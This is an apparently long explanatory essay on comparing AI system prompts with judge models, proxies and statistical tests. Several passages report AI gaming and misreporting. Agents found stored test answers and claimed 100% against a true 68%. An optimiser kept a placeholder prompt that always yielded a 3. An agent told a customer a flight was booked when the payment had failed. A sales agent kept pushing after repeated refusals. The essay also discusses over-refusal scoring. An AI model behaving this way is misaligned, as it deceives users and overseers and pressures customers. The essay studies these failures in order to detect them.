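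A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users, so a change can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. After a bug, she has 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each, for a total of 22.5. Her total rises by 12.5% even though she comes back less often and needs more searches each time.

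Usage can rise when a system succeeds less often, because people retry. If the success rate per attempt falls from 80% to 60%, users who retry until they succeed need an average of 1.67 attempts per task instead of 1.25. Logged activity rises by a third, but users complete no more tasks.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to increase sessions per user, because satisfied users return. They also want queries per session to fall, but only if users still complete their tasks, since a fall can also mean that users gave up. They warn against any measure that a clearly bad change could improve. Messages per customer would be such a measure for the boot company's assistant, because vaguer answers would raise it.

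Return visits are a better measure of helpfulness for a search engine than for a support assistant. People often have something new to search for, but a customer who contacts a boot company three times in a week probably still has an unsolved problem, such as boots that don't fit.

### Judge scores and actual sales

A judge model reads the conversation itself, so its scores could be higher for a good second visit than for a bad one. Testing this means comparing the scores with what happened afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did in their matchmaking study. The customers were parents deciding whether to pay for help finding a partner for an adult child.

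The platform's log held 59,316 conversations with human agents, 319 of which had led to a purchase. Chen and colleagues drew 25 conversations that had ended in a purchase and 35 that hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

| What the judge scored | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Drawing out the customer's needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 0.35 |
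| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| **Overall score** | **0.27** |

Only the first two points in the table are significantly linked to purchases after correction for testing seven points. The next four may also matter, because a sample of 60 is too small to detect weak links reliably. The overall score did worse than its two best parts, as expected if it averages useful and useless information, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

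The correlations also depend on the makeup of the sample, in which buyers were 42% of the conversations, compared with about 0.5% in the full log. If the gap in overall scores between buyers and non-buyers were the same across the whole log, the correlation would be about 0.04 instead of 0.27. The judge's score is therefore some help in telling a group of successful conversations from a group of unsuccessful ones, but would be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular parent will buy.

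Chen and colleagues then changed the weights, raising pacing from 20% of the overall score to 40% and dropping memory. The correlation with purchases rose to 0.35. They also chose weights using three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in three of four attempts, but each test set had 15 conversations. A team with its own outcome data could do the same for its rubric, preferably with a larger sample.

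Chen and colleagues used scores to compare two versions of the prompts for an AI sales agent, but they didn't measure purchases under either one. A prompt that improves the pacing score may not increase sales. As they point out, a parent who already wants to buy is easy to talk to and may make any agent look well paced. The version with the higher quality score (2.99 against 2.91) failed a test of whether the agent recognises a polite refusal, so the team chose the other.

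Scoring single replies would have hidden the AI agent's main fault, which was that it kept selling after the customer said no. At 50 points in successful human conversations, its next message won 19 comparisons with the human agent's message, lost 19 and tied 12. It did much worse over whole conversations. In 6 of the 10 conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, the customer turned down the sales pitch at least three times and the AI kept going.

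Even the purchase is a proxy. Half of the successful conversations showed problems with trust after the sale, and refunds came up in many of them. A prompt that raised sales by pressing hesitant parents harder would score well on this measure, even though some of those parents would soon want refunds.

### Prompts written by a program

In automated prompt optimisation, software both writes and selects the prompts. A language model generates a new prompt, a program runs it on a set of tasks and scores the results, and the best prompt so far becomes the starting point for the next one. A developer who rewrites a prompt by hand does much the same, but the program can try far more versions and doesn't screen out absurd ones.

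*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype of a program for tuning a prompt that told a judge model how to rate code from 1 to 5. The program was supposed to bring the judge's ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One proposed change replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program kept the placeholder prompt.

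This worked because the reference ratings averaged close to 3. If three references are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33. A judge that always answers 3 lowers the error to 0.67 without looking at the code, so anyone who read the winning prompt would have rejected it.

In another of Wahi's cases, agents found the test answers stored in their working environment and passed 100% of the test, when their true pass rate was 68%. In a further case, a wrong label in the test data led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. This is one engineer's account of his own systems, based on small test sets, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. But it does show that the software or the labels can be at fault, as well as the judge.

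### From practice tasks to new ones

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested how much of an optimised prompt's gain survives on new tasks. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. One system prompt covers planning and writing, and another covers the search. An optimiser called GEPA rewrote both, using 24 tasks to get ideas and another 24 to choose between candidates. The researchers then compared the original and winning prompts on 500 tasks about topics that the optimiser had never seen. A report scored 0 if its answer was wrong, and otherwise up to 1 depending on its citations. They ran the whole optimisation three times:

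| Run | Gain on the 24 tasks used for choosing | Gain on 500 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The prompts were better by this measure, and in every run the gain on new tasks was too large to be chance. But a team that looked only at the first run's 24 tasks would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to choosing the prompt that scored highest on a few tasks with a noisy judge, the same effect that inflates the score of the best of twenty variants.

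They had expected to blame memorisation. Nearly half of the first run's winning prompt was a list of practice questions with their answers, some of them wrong. Yet on those exact questions the prompt gained only 0.090, hardly more than on new topics, so the list seems to have been dead weight. (With 24 questions, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.)

The useful part of the prompt was a few rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim. When Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised material and kept the rules, the prompt retained 0.047 of a 0.083 gain on 100 new tasks, though a gain that small could be chance. They describe this version as hand-written and suggest that practitioners could get most of the benefit by writing the rules themselves. But they made it by cutting down the winning prompt, and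 someone starting from scratch might not have thought of the same rules.

They also claim that the gain depends on detailed feedback. In the main runs, the model proposing changes was given the reasons each citation had lost marks. When it received only a single number, the average result on new tasks was 0.021 worse than with the original prompt. That average covers two runs, one of which produced no improvement to adopt, so the evidence that a bare number does harm comes from a single run. Still, it is plausible that a model will write better rules if its feedback includes what went wrong.

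Testing a prompt on new tasks can detect luck and memorisation but not judge bias, because the same judge scores the new tasks. Lumer and colleagues ran two small checks for this bias. On 12 tasks, a judge from another company scored the gain at 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. One researcher also labelled citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with them 80% of the time on whether a source supported the claim. Length doesn't explain the gain either, since the reports stayed at about 3,200 tokens. The optimised prompt did make the agent read more, which raised its total token use by about 32%.

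### The same prompts before another judge

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with two judges in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using either Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Both judges then scored the resulting answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt in points out of 100.

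| Model answering | Tuned to Qwen3, scored by Qwen3 | Tuned to Qwen3, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned to DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Tuned to DeepSeek, scored by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt also raised scores with the judge it wasn't tuned to, which suggests the optimiser hadn't only found one judge's quirks. The gain with that other judge ranged from about a third of the original gain to well above it. For three of the four models, the prompt tuned to Qwen3 even beat the prompt tuned to DeepSeek when DeepSeek was the judge.

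Elganayni and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise prompts with a lenient judge. They found that DeepSeek's criticism led to narrow prohibitions, some tied to particular exam cases, while Qwen3's led to general advice on structuring an answer. This is a reasonable account of these prompts, but two judges that also differ in many other ways are too few to establish a rule about leniency.

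Tuning to several judges at once did worse. When Qwen3-32B answered and only the lowest of the judges' scores counted, the gain was just 0.79 points. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points with Qwen3 as the judge and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek. All three changes are small enough that the prompt may have made no difference. Elganayni and colleagues think the judges' conflicting criticisms cancelled out.

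Two judges may agree because they share a bias. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to ten of the questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All of the improved answers were also longer, and many judges favour longer answers. The original prompt had real faults (in one case its wording kept the model from the correct answer), so some of the improvement is probably genuine. But ten answers chosen for their large gains can't show how much, and no lawyers rated a random sample.

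*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) ran a similar check on its own method. It took ten prompts from that method and ten from a rival, all selected with Llama 3.3 as the judge, and had judges from other model families score the same answers. The new method stayed ahead with every judge, which supports its claim to be the better optimiser. But if Llama 3.3's biases had inflated both sets of scores equally, the comparison wouldn't show it.

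### Failed runs that a judge passes

For an agent that carries out tasks, there is often a fact that settles whether it succeeded, such as whether a booking exists. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used such facts to check judge models. Their main measure is the false-pass rate:

false-pass rate = failed runs that the judge passes / all failed runs

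In one run, an airline's booking system rejected a payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed the run.

Quinn and colleagues used GEPA to improve that rubric, this time scoring each version by how often the judge's verdict matched the real outcome. They then tested it on 62 new customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed. The judge passed 9 of the failed runs with the general rubric (17.3%) and 6 with the new one (11.5%). That is a third fewer, a difference of only three runs, though they describe it as about half as often. The new rubric made almost no difference on a shopping task, where the judge passed 22 of 47 failed runs with it and 23 with the old one.

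The false-pass rate isn't enough to evaluate a judge, because a judge that fails every run gets a perfect 0%. In the customer-service test, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs with either rubric. With the new rubric, it passed 8 runs in total, 6 of which had failed the task. Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly failing a good run only leads to a retry. That may be true when the judge screens individual runs, but a team that uses it to choose between prompts could discard the better prompt. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a current large model would probably do better.

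A judge whose false-pass rate differs between two prompts can show a gain when performance hasn't changed, as can a refusal detector whose error rate differs. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks under either prompt, and the judge passes 95% of the completed tasks. Under the old prompt, the judge also passes 10% of the failures, so the overall pass rate is 61%. The new prompt tells the agent to finish with a confident summary, and the judge now passes 30% of the failures, which raises the pass rate to 69%. An optimiser would keep the new prompt for its 8 extra points, and more customers would go to the airport wrongly believing they had a booking.

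## How to compare two system prompts

A team has to decide what it wants to improve before it sees any scores, and design the comparison so that no single proxy determines the choice. Otherwise, it may adopt a prompt that only makes failed tasks sound successful.

### Deciding what counts

The outcome is the result the team would act on if they could see it for every request. For the boot company, an answer might pass if it is correct under the shop's policies, covers everything the customer asked and tells her what to do next. Someone has to write this down as a pass-or-fail rule, with the policies attached, so that two people grading the same answer will usually agree. The team can still record token counts, refusals and judge scores, but only to help explain the outcome.

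The team has to choose the outcome measure before seeing the results because some measure nearly always improves by chance. If a new prompt has no effect on five unrelated measures, at least one will still improve 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and a team that hasn't already chosen may sincerely decide that this was the one that mattered.

An outcome can also be too broad to show an effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as accepting human oversight. In a pilot, two of seven tendencies clearly shifted, but the overall score across all seven didn't. Kaplan then studied those two with new questions, because the pilot had determined which tendencies to study. A team whose pilot suggests that a new prompt worsens only the responses to refund requests can make those responses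 the outcome, as long as it tests the prompt on refund requests it hasn't used yet.

### The same tasks under both prompts

If each prompt gets its own set of tasks, part of the difference in scores comes from one set being easier. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends running competing prompts or models on the same questions and analysing the difference in scores on each question.

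Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks. Suppose the old prompt solves 70% of tasks and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With separate sets of tasks, the number needed for each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under the two prompts.

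With the same tasks under both prompts, only the tasks on which the prompts disagree affect the comparison. Score a task −1 if only the old prompt solves it, +1 if only the new one does, and 0 otherwise. The variance of this score is almost exactly the share of tasks on which they disagree. If that share is 10%, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

The team now needs 1,740 responses instead of 7,520. On about 87 tasks, one prompt will succeed and the other will fail. If the new prompt has really lowered the success rate by 3 points, the old prompt will be the one that succeeds on about 57 of those tasks, and the new one on about 30. The McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each prompt were equally likely to be the one that succeeded.

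The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption, and at 20% the team would need twice as many tasks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a median disagreement of 12% across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Two prompts may disagree more or less often than that, so the team should measure the rate in a pilot.

A comparison should also run the old prompt against itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. The average difference between the two runs should be close to zero, and any differences on individual tasks come from the model's randomness or the grading. If two runs of the old prompt give different results on 8% of tasks, most of a 10% difference between the old and new prompts may not be caused by the rewrite. A null test can also expose faults in the set-up, such as a date that changed between runs.

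Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that on 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

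A set of similar tasks, such as 20 rewordings of one complaint about a late parcel, gives less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error look about a third of its true size.

### What "no regression found" leaves open

Many teams test a prompt on a few hundred tasks and release it if they find no significant drop. If they run the old and new prompts on the same 300 tasks and the outcomes differ on 10% of them, the chance of detecting a true 3-point fall is about 38%. Typically, the new prompt would fail 20 tasks that the old one passed and pass 10 that the old one failed, which gives p = 0.10 on the McNemar test. The team would report no significant regression, even though its best estimate is a loss of 3.3 points.

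With unpaired sets of 300 tasks each, the chance of detection falls to about 12%. So when someone says a prompt passed all its evaluations, it is worth asking how large a drop those evaluations could have detected.

A better approach is to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team agrees in advance to accept. The team then adopts the new prompt only if it can rule out a larger loss. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, requires the whole 95% interval for the loss to lie below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an estimated loss of 0.5 points would pass if its interval ran from −1.4 to 2.4, but not if it ran from −3.1 to 4.1.

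Non-inferiority tests are common in drug trials where giving patients a placebo would be unethical, and FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers them. The trade publication Pink Sheet quotes a description of the usual margin as "the largest loss of effect that would be clinically acceptable". It also reports that AstraZeneca called the definition "hopelessly subjective" in comments on the draft guidance. The objection is fair, but the decision is no less subjective when the margin is left unstated. Somebody should have to agree to the margin, because at 10,000 requests a month, a 2-percentage-point margin means the boot company will accept up to 200 more customers a month going without proper help.

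Smaller margins require many more tasks. If the two prompts are really equally good and disagree on 10% of tasks, an 80% chance of passing requires about 870 tasks with a margin of 3 points, 1,960 with 2 points and 7,840 with 1 point. If the new prompt is really 1 point worse, a 3-point margin also requires about 1,960 tasks, because only 2 points separate the true loss from the margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a 3-point margin on 542 coding tasks to test one form of compression at four model sizes. The model with 3 billion parameters passed easily, while those with 1.5 billion and 7 billion just missed, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The test couldn't rule out a 3-point loss for those two models, but it didn't show that compression harmed them.

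A non-inferiority margin suits a prompt meant to save tokens, because the team doesn't expect it to improve answers. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a method counts as an efficiency gain if its outcome is non-inferior and it clearly uses less of some resource, so a line such as "be concise" would have to keep answers within the margin and clearly save tokens. If the team compared prompts on tokens per solved task instead, a large saving could make up for worse answers.

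Losses can also add up. If each of five successive revisions may be up to 2 points worse than the prompt it replaces, the last could be 10 points worse than the original. The team should therefore compare every new version with a fixed reference prompt as well as with the current one.

Two prompts with the same success rate can still differ in ways that matter. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those the two got different items right. If a new prompt fixes the answers to 40 questions about boot colours and breaks the answers to 40 about refund deadlines, the success rate stays the same. The team should list the tasks the new prompt broke as well as the difference in the totals.

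### Removing one line at a time

A rewrite usually changes many lines at once, so comparing whole prompts doesn't show which line made the difference. A team can find out through ablations, removing one line at a time and rerunning the same tasks. Ablations revealed the harm from Claude Code's length limits.

If a prompt has 30 lines and none of them matters, testing each at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm 79% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's procedure to correct for this. With 30 tests, the strongest result has to reach p = 0.05 / 30 ≈ 0.0017, which roughly doubles the number of tasks needed to detect the same effect. It takes fewer tasks to treat the first round as a screen and retest only the flagged lines on new tasks.

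Removing one line at a time can miss the effect of lines that do the same thing. Suppose a prompt contains both "keep answers short" and "leave out background", and either one is enough to make the assistant omit a needed warning. The success rate is 67% with one or both lines and 70% with neither. Removing either line alone shows no effect, although the two together lower the success rate by 3 points. The team has to test all four combinations to see this. It can't test every combination in a 30-line prompt, since there are about a billion, but it can test combinations of lines with similar purposes.

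### An experiment with several factors

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, preprint, July 2026) used one to study prompt format and the number of instructions. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules, such as required words and an exact number of paragraphs. The rules were formatted as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for each of the 48 combinations, or 960 essays.

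This design uses the same 960 essays to compare system prompt with user message (480 each) and the four formats with one another (240 each). It also shows whether one factor's effect depends on another. With 40 rules, Gemini Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower for prose than for plain text, while the gap for the other models was under 1 point. A team that tested formats with ten rules, or on another model, would have missed this.

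The effect of where the rules appeared also differed by model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. Compliance fell by 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, which Eliav treats as a real effect. But that estimate uses only 80 essays per placement, and the intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that the 160 checks on one essay are independent. The two large effects are a good reason to run ablations on every model that will use the prompt.

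Eliav's main measure was the share of essays that followed every rule. The last column below, added here for comparison, shows what this share would be if each rule had a constant, independent 95% chance of being followed.

| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini Flash | Qwen 27B | Constant 95% per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 35.0% | 35.8% |
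| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Eliav describes a "hard floor" at 80 rules and advises developers to redesign a prompt once it has about 40. But Qwen 27B's results are close to the last column, so its decline may come mostly from having more rules to break. Claude Sonnet 5 does seem to get worse at each rule. Its results are equivalent to following each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40, though these figures are rough because some of Eliav's rules were harder than others. This measure also counts an essay that breaks one of 80 rules as a complete failure, even though a customer might not notice the broken rule.

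A second experiment tested recall of facts about an invented world, varying the format and length of the documents from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku got 38.3% of the questions right when the facts were in plain text and 82–87% in the other formats. No format was best throughout. The study varied instruction count and context length in separate experiments, so it can't show whether a long list of rules does more harm in a long context.

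None of the 5,760 responses to questions about missing facts contained an invented answer. A model that declined every question would also score perfectly, because declining was the correct response to all of these. Such a model would score poorly on Youden's J, which also counts refusals of questions the model could have answered. On questions containing a false statement that the documents could correct, Claude Haiku's refusals rose from 0% at the shortest length to 89.6% at 128,000 tokens.

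Eliav also shows why the tasks need to stay the same. Gemini Flash's recall of facts in Markdown appeared to improve from 90% to 100% when the context doubled from 256,000 tokens, but the questions were different at each length. Recall showed no such improvement when the same 20 questions were asked at every length.

The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and its text sometimes contradicts its own figures. For example, tables are described as the worst or joint-worst format for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, but their 81.7% result was second best. The study's design is a better guide for other teams than its exact thresholds.

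### Correcting a judge with human labels

Eliav's software could check every rule exactly. But a person usually has to decide whether a customer got the help she needed, and people can't grade thousands of answers for every edit. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates et al., 2023) combines many automated judge scores with a small number of human labels.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 2,000 responses. People grade another 200 from the same kinds of requests, and the judge grades those too. On the 200, the judge passes 72% and the people pass 64%, so the judge is too generous by 8 points. The corrected estimate is

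0.70 − (0.72 − 0.64) = 0.62

This is lower than the human figure of 0.64 because, going by the judge's scores, the 200 responses were slightly better than the rest. As with a refusal detector, the labelled responses have to be a random sample of those the team cares about.

The 95% interval is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(variance of judge − human / 200 + variance of judge / 2,000)

If the judge disagrees with the human labels on 16% of the labelled responses, this gives 0.62 ± 0.058. The human labels alone would give 0.64 ± 0.067, so 2,000 judge scores add about as much information as 64 more human labels. A more accurate judge would add more. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight of the judge's scores. In this example the best weight is about 0.63, which gives 0.627 ± 0.052. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight, the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge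 is biased.

The team has to make a separate correction for each prompt. Suppose it labels 200 responses under a new, more confident prompt as well:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge on 2,000 responses | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Judge on 200 labelled responses | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| People on the same 200 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The judge's scores show a 6-point gain, but the corrected estimates show a 2-point loss. If the team had subtracted the old prompt's 8 points from both scores, the gain would still be 6 points, because subtracting the same number from both can't change the difference between them.

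A judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change, as Kaplan argues, but a new system prompt often changes the features that affect those biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists verbosity among the features that influence judges, and one line in a system prompt can change the verbosity of every response.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how a poor judge can distort a comparison, though its example compares two models rather than two prompts. On biology questions, one model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the other's. One judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33.0 points behind. *PPI++*, with a separate correction for each model, correctly put it ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. According to the paper, a team with such a poor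 judge should distrust all of the estimates.

Correcting the judge also doesn't remove the need for a large sample. In the example with two prompts, the 2-point difference is uncertain by roughly 8 points either way. The labels give the team good reason to doubt the judge's 6-point gain, but they don't show that the new prompt is worse. Labelling the same requests under both prompts would reduce the uncertainty, for the same reason that pairing tasks does.

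The correction also can't fix human labels that are a poor proxy for helpfulness, because it moves the judge's score towards those labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that in one set of human preference votes, people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. If those people prefer answers just because they are longer, a score corrected with their votes will have the same bias. Length control could reduce this bias, but it wouldn't help when a labeller passes "Yes, we open from 10 to 4 on Sunday" without checking the opening hours. Labellers therefore need the shop's actual policies, and where a later record exists, such as an issued refund, the team should use that instead of a label.

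### A measure kept out of the search

Once a team has picked a prompt by a judge's score, that score is no longer independent evidence that the prompt is good. The team needs at least one measure that it didn't use to write or select the prompt. For example, it could grade task success on new requests. The requests also have to be new because a prompt fitted to the old ones can still score well on them under a new measure.

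A held-out measure becomes part of the search if the team uses it repeatedly. Suppose five finalists are no better than the current prompt, and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the team tests them in turn until one does, it has a 12% chance of adopting one of them. The team should therefore count every test on the measure, including failed ones, and replace the tasks from time to time.

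When the held-out measure and the proxy disagree, the team should read the transcripts. The most useful transcripts are those where the judge prefers the new prompt's answer but it failed the task, or prefers the old prompt's answer but the new one succeeded. If one fault causes a tenth of the disagreements, a random sample of 30 disagreements has a 96% chance of including at least one example of it.

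Reading the responses can reveal scoring errors. When Eliav inspected Gemini Flash's failures under prose and table formats, many were real, because the responses contained no essay, only the end of what seemed to be the model's hidden check of the rules. But some of Qwen's apparent failures contained a complete essay that met the requirements, mixed in with planning notes or repeated text, and Eliav rescored them. Singh found a much larger scoring effect on a mathematics benchmark, where changing the software that extracts the final answer raised one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses.

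### Edits that can't wait for a full evaluation

A team that edits its prompt every day will object that it doesn't have time for all this. If grading takes three minutes per response, the 1,740 responses in the paired test take 87 hours. Meanwhile, customers keep getting the old prompt's mistakes. A wrong returns deadline shouldn't stay in the prompt for a week while the team labels answers to unrelated questions.

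For some edits, a quick check can measure the outcome directly. If the edit corrects a phone number, the team can ask for it in twenty different ways and check whether the assistant gives the right number. If another program has to read the assistant's output, software can check whether the format is valid. Running about 30 ordinary tasks will also catch most serious failures, since an edit that breaks a tenth of all tasks will break at least one of the 30 about 96% of the time.

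A team can also use a quick proxy to reject bad candidates before a fuller test. If a judge scores a variant 15 points below the current prompt, the team can usually drop it. The team may lose a good prompt, but no customer will get worse answers. Accepting a prompt based on a proxy score alone is riskier, especially when the edit directly changes the proxy, as "be concise" changes the token count.

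Most daily edits probably have effects too small for any realistic evaluation to detect. Measuring a half-percentage-point change would take about 31,000 paired tasks if the two prompts' results differed on 10% of them. The team can instead batch a week's edits and test whether the new prompt is worse than the last fully tested one by more than a set margin (a non-inferiority test). If it fails, the team can run ablations to look for the cause. A good edit can hide a bad one in the same batch, so the team should separately test edits that affect length, refusals or anything involving money. A gradual release, like the one Anthropic adopted for risky changes, limits how many users a missed fault can affect.

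Each weekly test also shows whether the proxies moved in the same direction as the graded outcome. After a year, the team will have about 50 comparisons and can see which proxies have been reliable for which kinds of edit. If the judge's scores have moved with the graded outcome for edits that add facts but not for edits to tone, the team can use the judge alone for the daily changes to opening hours and prices, and keep the human graders for tone.
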